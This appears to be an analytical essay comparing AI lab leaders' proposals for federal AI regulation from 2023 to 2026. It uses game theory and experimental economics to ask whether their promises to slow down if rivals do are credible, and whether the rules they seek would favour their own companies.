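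IBM supported "precision regulation", which governs particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and Montgomery wanted neither a licensing regime nor a new agency. The law would define the riskiest uses, such as those involving elections, and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI and would assess the impact of high-risk systems. Existing regulators would enforce the rules in their own fields, which Montgomery thought would be quicker than setting up a new regulator. She conceded that some tools might need licences, and she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a specialised agency might one day be necessary.

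Hirono objected to IBM's approach because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses does little to address the tool itself. IBM's rules would also let a lab train ever more capable models as long as nobody put them to a forbidden use, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow the frontier down. Marcus's review would not have stopped training either. Only Altman's proposal covered the development of models as well as their release.

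### How the senators received a company that asked for rules

Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He and others were determined not to repeat what they saw as Congress's mistake of leaving the social media industry alone to see what happened. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

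The senators' doubts were mostly about whether an agency would work. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they are supposed to regulate, and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, then agreed that clearer laws would be good.

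Few people at the hearing questioned Altman's motives. Blumenthal remarked that industries often say they favour rules and then dislike every actual rule, but he sensed that Altman's willingness to be regulated was "genuine and authentic". Marcus, no ally of OpenAI, was sitting next to Altman and said his sincerity about his fears was obvious. Both may have been right, but Altman did not have to accept any particular rule that day, and Congress did not go on to create the agency.

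### "Disastrous": the testimony of May 2025

Two years later Altman testified again, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, began by praising Washington's "light touch" with the early internet, and blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. He also criticised people in the AI industry who had "foolishly" supported testing regimes and official guidance. Altman said he was inspired by Cruz's remarks.

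Altman accepted some regulation. "Of course, there need to be some guardrails," he said, but he added that companies also needed legal clarity and the ability to compete globally. He wanted "an approach like the internet", which Durbin had cited in 2023 as a warning about what happens when government stays out of the way. Altman admitted to another senator that the internet age had not done particularly well at protecting children.

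Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards for AI. Microsoft's president and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." In his 2023 written testimony, he had praised NIST's work on managing AI risks and said that OpenAI was studying how to apply it.

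When a senator asked how badly following the European Union into a heavy-handed system of prior approval would hurt America's chances in the AI race, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this answer with his earlier support for licensing. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that he urged lawmakers not to slow the country down in its race with China. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as marking a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders.

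Altman reversed himself on approval before release. In 2023 he proposed tests, overseen by a licensing agency, that a model would have to pass before deployment, which is a form of prior approval. He could have reconciled the two positions by saying that licences were meant for systems close to AGI and that the models of 2025 were not close enough, but he moved straight on to another point. The wording of the question explains some of the difference, since few witnesses would defend a process that a senator had just described as heavy-handed and European. Still, Altman could have replied that a lighter form of approval might work, and in 2023 he had accepted Graham's comparison with nuclear power without asking for anything lighter.

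Altman had already raised China in 2023. It was the first danger he mentioned to Welch, though he still thought an agency was worth the risk. By 2025 he was giving the worry about China much more weight, and he had a different audience. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that senators talked about reining AI in under President Biden and about building it out under President Trump. Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". If so, we should also discount the 2023 testimony, because it suited its audience just as well.

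### Amodei, from testing to disclosure and back

Amodei testified to the same Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, two months after Altman. He warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people to carry out biological attacks. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted new models to pass safety tests by third parties and government security experts before release. But he said the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

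Anthropic then spent several years asking for less than this. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) attributes this to uncertainty about the risks. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might itself misbehave dangerously, but less clear what form the risks would take, how to test for them and how to reduce them. A law written too early could have burdened companies with pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. So Anthropic asked for transparency rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use this information to write better rules. Anthropic supported state laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois.

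This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, though it fits awkwardly with Amodei's July 2023 request for compulsory tests before release. He also admitted in the essay that transparency had "felt like all that was possible", which is a judgement about politics as much as science.

He changed course because he thought the dangers had arrived. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to computer security, including at banks and in critical infrastructure, and he thought biological risks might follow soon. He now wanted an equivalent for AI of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the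 tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement known as "regulatory markets". In either case the power to block would apply only to the four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Limiting the power in this way makes it harder for an administration to punish a lab it dislikes, but it also prevents regulators from acting on other dangers, such as AI's ability to manipulate people, which Altman had named as a threshold in 2023.

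For fields that AI might speed up, such as drug development, Amodei was more worried that regulators would be too slow, and he suggested ways for the FDA to approve new treatments faster. He wrote that powerful AI systems might one day resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need tougher measures, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Within six months he was asking for a law that would control the pace of AI development.

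### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an AI equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), led by the United States and voluntary at first. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

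A body like this might meet Blumenthal's objection that regulators never have enough money or expertise. The labs could pay for it and lend it people who understand the models, and it could change its rules faster than Congress changes laws. But this would worsen the problem Hawley worries about, because the companies would be funding and advising the body meant to control them.

FINRA also has authority that a new AI body would lack. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels loses its business. While sharing remains voluntary, a lab that dislikes the standards can stay away, and the lab most willing to do so is probably the one the others most want to bind. Hassabis's plan would therefore start as a conditional commitment between labs and could become a binding rule only if Congress made membership compulsory.

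Amodei's private testers would have a smaller role. They would measure a model against set standards, and the government would decide whether to block it. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

On 2 September 2026 Altman gave an interview to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The Trump administration had been reviewing OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach the level of cyber capability that OpenAI labels "critical". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the review a "productive process" and said that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advanced. So he no longer minded officials examining a model before release, at least while the company could refuse.

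A week later, sixteen months after Altman used the word "disastrous", OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in Lehane's essay, which also urged voluntary standards in the meantime.

OpenAI could ask for mandatory rules without contradicting that word. Congress could require every lab to test its models and report the results without requiring approval before release. But Lehane wanted a standard for when to slow or stop development. If that standard were mandatory, it might restrict a lab more than a release licence would, because it would apply while the lab was still training the model.

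The company's second change of direction has an innocent explanation: the models had become more dangerous. Astra could do things that no model could do in May 2025. But this does not explain the first change, because Altman asked for less regulation in 2025 than in 2023, even though AI had become more capable.

### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law, with five principles that he thought any effective law should contain:

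1. Developers assess the risks of their models, and independent auditors check the assessments.
2. Outsiders test the models, and the government can block a model that is too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the labs.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. A developer may pass certain thresholds of capability only once it has the safeguards that go with them.

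The June proposal already covered testing and the power to block a release. In November Amodei extended that power to training, and added rules about how fast a lab may go. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If each model must wait *w* days before it starts on its successor, then a chain of models that build one another can have at most

365 / *w*

new generations in a year, however good AI becomes at AI research. A wait of 60 days allows about six generations and a wait of 90 days about four. In practice there would be fewer, because training also takes time. The rule puts no limit on how much more capable each generation is, and a lab could continue its research with older models during the wait.

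The fifth principle addresses the size of the steps by tying capabilities to safeguards. It closely resembles the thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed the same day, except that Amodei wanted Congress to enforce it.

Amodei's principles depend on one another. The government could not enforce the wait without embedded evaluators or something like them, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a lab is using an unreleased model in its research.

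Mowshowitz supports much of this, but he doubts in thezvi that the first three principles would have "teeth". Labs already test their models before release and use outside testers, so a law that requires tests may change little unless it also sets consequences for failing them. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily write an uninformative risk report that met the legal requirements, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too if they chose. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one compliance document for California's transparency law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He also thinks labs have given embedded evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

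These objections apply least to the waiting period, because whether a lab used the new model within 60 days is a yes-or-no question, while a risk assessment can be vague. The rule would still need to define what counts as helping to build a successor and what counts as a "new model", since a lab might call an improved system an update.

### Who could stop a lab, and when

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Whom it would cover | What it could stop |
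|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A new licensing agency, with independent auditors | Developers above a threshold of capability | Development and release |
| Marcus, May 2023 | A new agency, with outside scientists | Products for very large numbers of people | Wide release, with recall afterwards |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | Existing regulators | High-risk uses of AI | Particular uses |
| Amodei, June 2026 | The government, with public or private testers | Models above a threshold of computing power | Release, for four risks |
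| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry body like FINRA | Frontier labs | Nothing at first, since labs would take part voluntarily |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | National government | Frontier labs | Development, where safety standards require a lab to slow or stop |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government, with embedded evaluators | Frontier developers | Training and release |

The power to stop a release matters less than it did in 2023, when the main concern was what users might do with a chatbot. Altman's agency and Marcus's review would both have kept a dangerous product from the public. An agency that could block only releases would have no say over the research that labs now do with unreleased models. Amodei's November outline is the proposal most clearly designed to address that gap.

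The proposals also raise the question of preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules on a matter. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety but would accept preemption for everyday matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety.

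Marcus made the best argument for a single national rule in 2023. He said that if Missouri and California had different requirements, companies might have to train a separate model for each, which would take a lot of money and energy. The argument is strong for rules about what a chatbot may say, but much weaker for safety tests, because a lab can put the same model through a second test without retraining it. This supports Mowshowitz's distinction, since most of the everyday matters on which he would accept a national rule are ones where different state rules might require different models.

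Leaders have also taken different positions on liability, the duty to pay for harm. In 2023 Altman told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility, and he did not claim the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Montgomery said IBM wanted companies to keep legal protection only if they had taken reasonable care. Marcus thought lawsuits were useful but far too slow, since a case can take a decade.

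Amodei was more specific in November. He said that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that obeying the new federal law should not protect them from being sued. This is a concession, because companies that accept regulation often want immunity in return. He also argued that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agreed, on the grounds that the incentives "do not line up". One reason is that if a company's model caused a catastrophe that cost far more than the company was worth, the courts could make it pay for only a fraction of the damage. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it too little reason to be careful.

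## When does a promise to slow down if others do tell us anything?

A leader can ask for a law, or promise to slow down if rivals do, without giving anything up until the law passes or the rivals slow down. Such statements can still be informative, since people often tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. How much a promise tells us depends on whether the leader would want to keep it when the time came, and whether he would make it even if he didn't want to keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps with both questions.

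### Two games

Suppose two labs compete, and each lab's leader must decide whether to slow down or race before he knows what the other has decided. Each outcome has a number for how much each leader likes it, counting profit, safety and anything else he cares about. In each cell below, a leader's own number comes first and his rival's second. The numbers are illustrative.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

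| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **He slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **He races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows down, a leader gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, he gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. He does better by racing either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Promises do not help, because even a leader who fully believes his rival's promise does better by racing.

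In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a leader likes joint restraint better than getting ahead:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **He slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **He races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

He might feel this way because he thinks a rushed AI system could ruin everybody, himself included. But slowing down alone is still the worst outcome for him. If he thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to him on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). He should slow down when

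4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2.

A promise from the rival can matter here, because it might raise *p* from below one half to above it.

A leader who says "I would if they did" is claiming to be in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma the statement would be false, because he would race even if the others slowed down. He could still honestly ask for a law, because he gets 3 if everyone slows down and only 1 if everyone races. Suppose a law takes 2 points from any lab that races. Racing then gets him 2 against a rival who slows down and −1 against a rival who races, so slowing down is better for him in both cases. A request for regulation therefore fits either game, but Hassabis's answer at Davos, if he meant it, fits only the assurance game.

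A legal penalty of half a point would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, it would cut the confidence a leader needs in his rival from one half to one quarter. So a weak law could be quite useful, but only if the leaders are telling the truth about what they want.

Labs may be playing both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, labs might agree on a common safety test by talking but need enforcement to agree on a common speed. This is a modelling choice, though, and little evidence of how lab heads rank the outcomes.

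### Four rivals instead of one

Now let the leader in the assurance game have four rivals, and suppose he gains from slowing down only if all four do the same. He judges each of them 80% likely to reciprocate, which is fairly trusting. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four slow down is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

That is below one half, so he races. He would need to be about 84% sure that each rival would slow down before he did so himself. Everyone in this example might prefer joint restraint and think well of the others, yet they would all race.

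The result depends heavily on the assumption that he needs all four to slow down. If any three would be enough, because a single racer could not get far ahead, the chance rises to 0.82 and he slows down. Whether one holdout can spoil an agreement depends on how capable the holdout is. A lab a year behind the frontier might be safe to ignore for some time, but one level with the leaders would not be.

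### What makes restraint easier

The threshold of one half comes from the particular numbers in the table. For any numbers with the same ordering, a leader slows down when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (both race − slow alone) / (both slow − race alone).

In the assurance game above, the right-hand side is (1 − 0) / (4 − 3) = 1, which gives one half again.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate, and each corresponds to one part of this formula. High trust between developers means a high *p*. The other four are a large shared gain when both companies cooperate, a small loss for a company that cooperates when its rival does not, a small gain for a company that exploits its rival's cooperation, and a large shared loss when neither cooperates.

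A small change in the payoffs can be enough to make a leader slow down. Suppose slowing down alone is worth 0.5 to our leader instead of 0, perhaps because the slowdown is short and he could catch up afterwards. The right-hand side falls to one half, so he needs to be only one-third sure that his rivals will slow down too. The leader with four rivals, who was 41% sure, would now slow down. This is an argument for starting with brief slowdowns, which do little harm to a company if its rivals don't join in.

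All three researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They believed that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. That would make safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They recommended correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies that keep to high standards.

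Cooperation in their sense requires less than a slowdown, however. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes hard in research. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit this may be wrong, since in many industries later entrants have done better by learning from the pioneer. If it is wrong for AI, labs have less reason to race, and leaders who blame competition for their speed have a weaker excuse.

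Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. This implies that the prisoner's dilemma results partly from weak laws, which a government could change.

### When labs can watch each other

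Real labs do not choose once. They release a model, see what their rivals do, and choose again. This makes a conditional promise worth more, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both leaders slow down in every round until one of them races, after which both race for good. A leader who keeps his word gets 3 every round. One who breaks it gets 4 once and 1 from then on. Let *d* be the weight he gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping his word pays if

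3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 1/3.

If rivals need *k* rounds to notice that he has broken his word, he gets the 4 for *k* rounds, and the condition for keeping it becomes *dᵏ* ≥ 1/3. A leader who counts the next round half as much as this one will keep a promise that rivals can check after one round, since 0.5 is above one third. The same leader, with the same wishes, will break it if checking takes two rounds, since 0.25 is below one third.

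*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in September in response to Amodei's essay and the replies to it, gives a much fuller version of this. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's capability rises.

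What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how much the danger reduces the value of racing:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain joint pacing.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

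The middle range resembles the assurance game. In the low range, the danger is so small that both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that care only about profit would not want to pace there even if they trusted each other completely. In one example from the middle range, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead that slows down until the rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start. That loss is small, but enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

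Some leaders say both that AI is extremely dangerous and that they cannot slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that faces a high enough risk would slow down for a while on its own, out of self-interest. The firm's only reason for caution in the model is the risk to its own profits, so a leader who also cared about other people would have more reason to slow down. The greater the danger a leader describes, the harder it is for him to explain why he cannot slow down alone.

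He could reply that the model has only two firms, no foreign government and a steady rate of safety progress that neither firm can influence. Also, if capability is already too far ahead of safety in the model, the leading firm races forever even under the strategy meant to produce pacing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and waiting would itself be dangerous. A leader might believe that his industry has already reached that point, though that would be an odd belief for someone proposing to pace.

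Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each firm keeps a new model to itself for a fixed time before releasing it, so its rival learns of a breach late. Pacing then survives any delay at high risk, but in the middle range of risk it survives only if the delay is short enough. Labs use new models internally first, so a promise to pace is more believable if outsiders can see what is happening inside. Embedded evaluators might give outsiders that view, if what they see reaches the rivals or someone the rivals trust.

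### A model in which openness does harm

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older model, suggests the opposite about openness. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has some enmity *e* towards the others, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

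If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, so it chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take no risks at all, and five teams have a 60% chance of disaster.

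In this model, rivals who dislike and distrust each other are therefore more dangerous than rivals who wouldn't much mind losing to one another. By that measure, Amodei's remark that he and Hassabis could work things out is relevant to safety, and so is OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival win.

Then the three researchers let every team see the others' capabilities. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% with two teams, and from 80% to about 83% with five. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. By this reasoning, OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity scores might make the race worse.

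I think the two models disagree about openness because their firms can do different things with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, so a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating has a reason not to cheat. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if the labs also have an agreement that one of them could break, since otherwise it mostly helps each lab judge how fast it must move to compete.

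### What cheap talk can convey

Even when a promise would be worth believing, rivals still have to decide whether to believe it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can sometimes be informative. They imagine a firm filling a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her, she will tell the firm how able she is, and it will be right to believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

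Most cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information, but only roughly. Suppose a lab knows how strict a safety rule its models need, on a scale from 0 to 1. The government wants to set that rule and, before it hears from the lab, thinks every value equally likely. The lab would like the rule to be 0.1 stricter than necessary, because strict rules hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt the lab. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rule that is set and the rule it wants.

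The government cannot trust an exact figure from the lab, because the lab would add 0.1 to it. But the lab can believably report whether the right value is below or above 0.3. The government then sets the rule in the middle of the reported range, at 0.15 or 0.65. If the right value is 0.2, the lab would like a rule of 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If the lab wanted a rule at least 0.25 stricter than the right value, it could not believably report anything.

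Many of the leaders' offers leave out how much they would slow down and who would check. This vagueness doesn't necessarily mean bad faith, because a rough statement may be the most that an interested party can get others to believe. A government also learns less from a lab's support for a rule the more that rule would help the lab against its competitors.

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a statement of intent. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. "I will slow down" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it passes the first, because a leader whose rival believes him and slows down gets 4 by slowing too and 3 by racing.

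### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the statement fails the second test. A leader in the assurance game who has already decided to race gets 3 if his rival slows down and 1 if his rival races, so he too wants his rival to slow down. He will therefore promise restraint just as a sincere leader would, and a listener cannot tell them apart. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

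Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help people reach the better outcome. If a leader expects others to believe his promise to slow down, his best choice is to keep it. They apply the same reasoning to two firms that dominate a market, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker would like the other firm to cut its output whether or not he means to cut his own, so the offer proves nothing. Yet competition law discourages such conversations between rivals, presumably because they sometimes work.

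Two groups of economists tested who was right. Gary Charness recruited 252 students in Barcelona, mostly from economics, business and the humanities, and paid them according to how they did. He paired them anonymously in each of ten rounds. One member of each pair marked a slip of paper to show which of two moves he intended to play, and then both chose their moves. The payoffs were structured as in Aumann's game, so a player gained from the other's cooperation whatever he planned to do himself.

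In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton had 160 volunteers in Manchester play ten rounds, each against a new partner. Both partners announced their intentions at the same moment by computer. Half of the sessions used a game to which Aumann's objection applies. The other half used a very similar game in which a player who chose the safe move got the same amount whatever his partner did, so he had no reason to mislead his partner.

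| Experiment | Game | Communication | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | Aumann's type | None | 16% |
| Charness | Aumann's type | Promise, then choice | 86% |
| Charness | Aumann's type | Choice, then promise | 38% |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma | Promise, then choice | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues | Aumann's type | None | 5.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | Aumann's type | Both announce, then choose | 18.5% |
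| Clark and colleagues | No reason to mislead | None | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues | No reason to mislead | Both announce, then choose | 70% |

The prisoner's dilemma result is the least surprising. Players promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds, making 71 promises in all, and kept 7 of them. So people will readily promise restraint and then race if racing benefits them more.

The two experiments had opposite results for Aumann's type of game. In Barcelona, a promise raised cooperation from 16% to 86%. In Manchester, when both partners had announced that they would cooperate, both did so only 32 times out of 130 (25%). In the game where nobody had a reason to mislead, pairs kept 137 of 148 such agreements (93%).

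Charness then ran the Manchester payoffs with his own method and still got 84% cooperation, so the payoffs do not explain the difference. He suggests that simultaneous announcements by both players may be harder to interpret than one person's promise, that a written promise may seem more serious than one on a screen, or that students in the two cities may have expected different things of the other player.

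Those expectations matter because, with the Manchester payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is more than seven-eighths likely to cooperate. In Manchester, only about half of those who had agreed to cooperate did so, and a player did better by breaking his word. In Barcelona about nine in ten did, so a player did better by keeping it. The same promise can therefore be informative in one group and nearly uninformative in another, and each group's beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling.

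Cooperation was also much lower, at 38%, when Charness made players choose before they sent their message and everyone knew this, though it varied a lot between groups. A lab head who offers to slow down after ordering the chips for his next training run is more like these players than those who promised first. His rivals might reasonably give more weight to an offer he makes before he has committed the money.

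These results don't apply directly to AI companies. The students earned about ten dollars on average and did not know whom they were playing. Lab heads know each other, will deal with each other again and have a reputation to lose, which should make their promises more reliable. But they also have billions of dollars at stake and more than one rival. Charness cites earlier work in which small fixed groups learned to cooperate in a game of this kind and large groups did not.

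### Acts that an insincere leader would not copy

If sincere and insincere leaders would say the same things, we can look at what they do. A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would not find worth imitating. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value education even if it taught nothing useful. If able people find studying easier, they may be willing to study for longer than less able people, which would let employers tell them apart.

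Suppose a lab leader who delays for six months gains a reputation for caution, worth 2 to him, but loses 3 from the delay. An insincere leader would end up 1 worse off, so he doesn't delay. A sincere leader also values the extra time for safety work, say at 2, so he ends up 1 better off and delays. We can therefore tell whether a leader is sincere by whether he delays.

A delay would no longer distinguish the two kinds of leader if a reputation for caution became worth 4, since both would then delay. That could happen if a strict law were close and a show of restraint might soften it. We would also learn little from a delay if the company lost nothing by it, for instance because the model was not ready. So to interpret a delay, we need to know what the company gave up and what it stood to gain.

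How much should a statement or an act change our minds? Suppose we start by thinking that a leader is as likely as not to be sincere, meaning that he really would slow down if his rivals did. Say that 90% of sincere leaders would make a public statement in favour of slowing down, and 70% of insincere ones would too. These figures are illustrations, as are all those in this example. Once he has made the statement, the probability that he is sincere is

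0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

Now suppose that half of sincere leaders would carry out some expensive act of restraint, and only 10% of insincere ones. If he does it, the probability, again starting from even odds, is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

A sceptic who initially thought the leader was 20% likely to be sincere would raise that estimate to 24% after the statement and 56% after the act.

A leader's failure to make the statement can tell us more than the statement itself. On the same figures, it lowers the probability that he is sincere from 50% to 25%, because nearly all sincere leaders would have made the statement. Failing to carry out the expensive act lowers the probability only to 36%, because half of sincere leaders would not have done it either. Repeating the statement adds almost no evidence, because anyone willing to make it once, sincerely or not, would probably make it again.

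The audience also matters. If only 30% of insincere leaders would back a slowdown in front of people who dislike the idea, such as a president who wants to win a race with China, the statement raises the probability that a leader is sincere to 0.75.

### What the four readings predict

The leaders' statements alone don't easily show which of the four readings, listed again in the table below, is right. But we would expect a leader to act differently next depending on which one is.

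A leader's lobbying is most useful for identifying a profit motive. If he wants everyone to slow down, he should accept rules that require some sacrifice from his own company, as long as they bind its rivals too. Lobbying does little to show whether he could do more alone, because he would want the law whether or not he could. To judge that, we have to compare the sacrifices he actually makes with how far ahead his company is.

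The most direct test of a leader's promise to slow down if rivals do is how he responds once they agree. But a rival can also agree publicly without meaning it, so a sincere leader might reasonably wait until somebody could verify that the rival was slowing down. While he waits, he should be trying to get that verification set up.

| Reading | Lobbying | Costly acts on his own | Once rivals agree |
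|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to go slower, and competition prevents him | Backs binding rules, including ones that cost his company | Small ones, up to what his lead allows | Pushes for verification, then slows down |
| He wants to go slower, and could do more alone than he admits | Also backs binding rules | Fewer or smaller than his lead would allow, with more under pressure from staff or the public | Slows down, perhaps by more than he had called possible |
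| He says what profits his company | Backs rules that burden rivals more, and fights those that cost him | Only those that pay for themselves | Disputes the terms, and keeps to them while they protect his position |
| He names conditions that he expects nobody ever to meet | Does little to bring the conditions about | None | Adds a new condition, or decides that the others have not really agreed |

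## Would the rules they ask for help their own companies?

We would expect a leader who mainly wants profit to ask for rules that burden his rivals more than his own company. Economists worked out decades ago how a company can gain from a rule that it must follow itself, and their work suggests what to look for in the proposals of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

### How a company can gain from regulation

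George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that regulators then run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can keep newcomers out of a market, which a company can rarely do alone. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let a new major airline start since 1938. Each airline gained far more from this than any one passenger lost in higher fares, so the airlines had much more reason to lobby. The licence for AI developers that Altman proposed in 2023 would also control who could enter the market. But industries do not always get their way. Congress opened the airline business to competition in 1978, although most of the big airlines objected.

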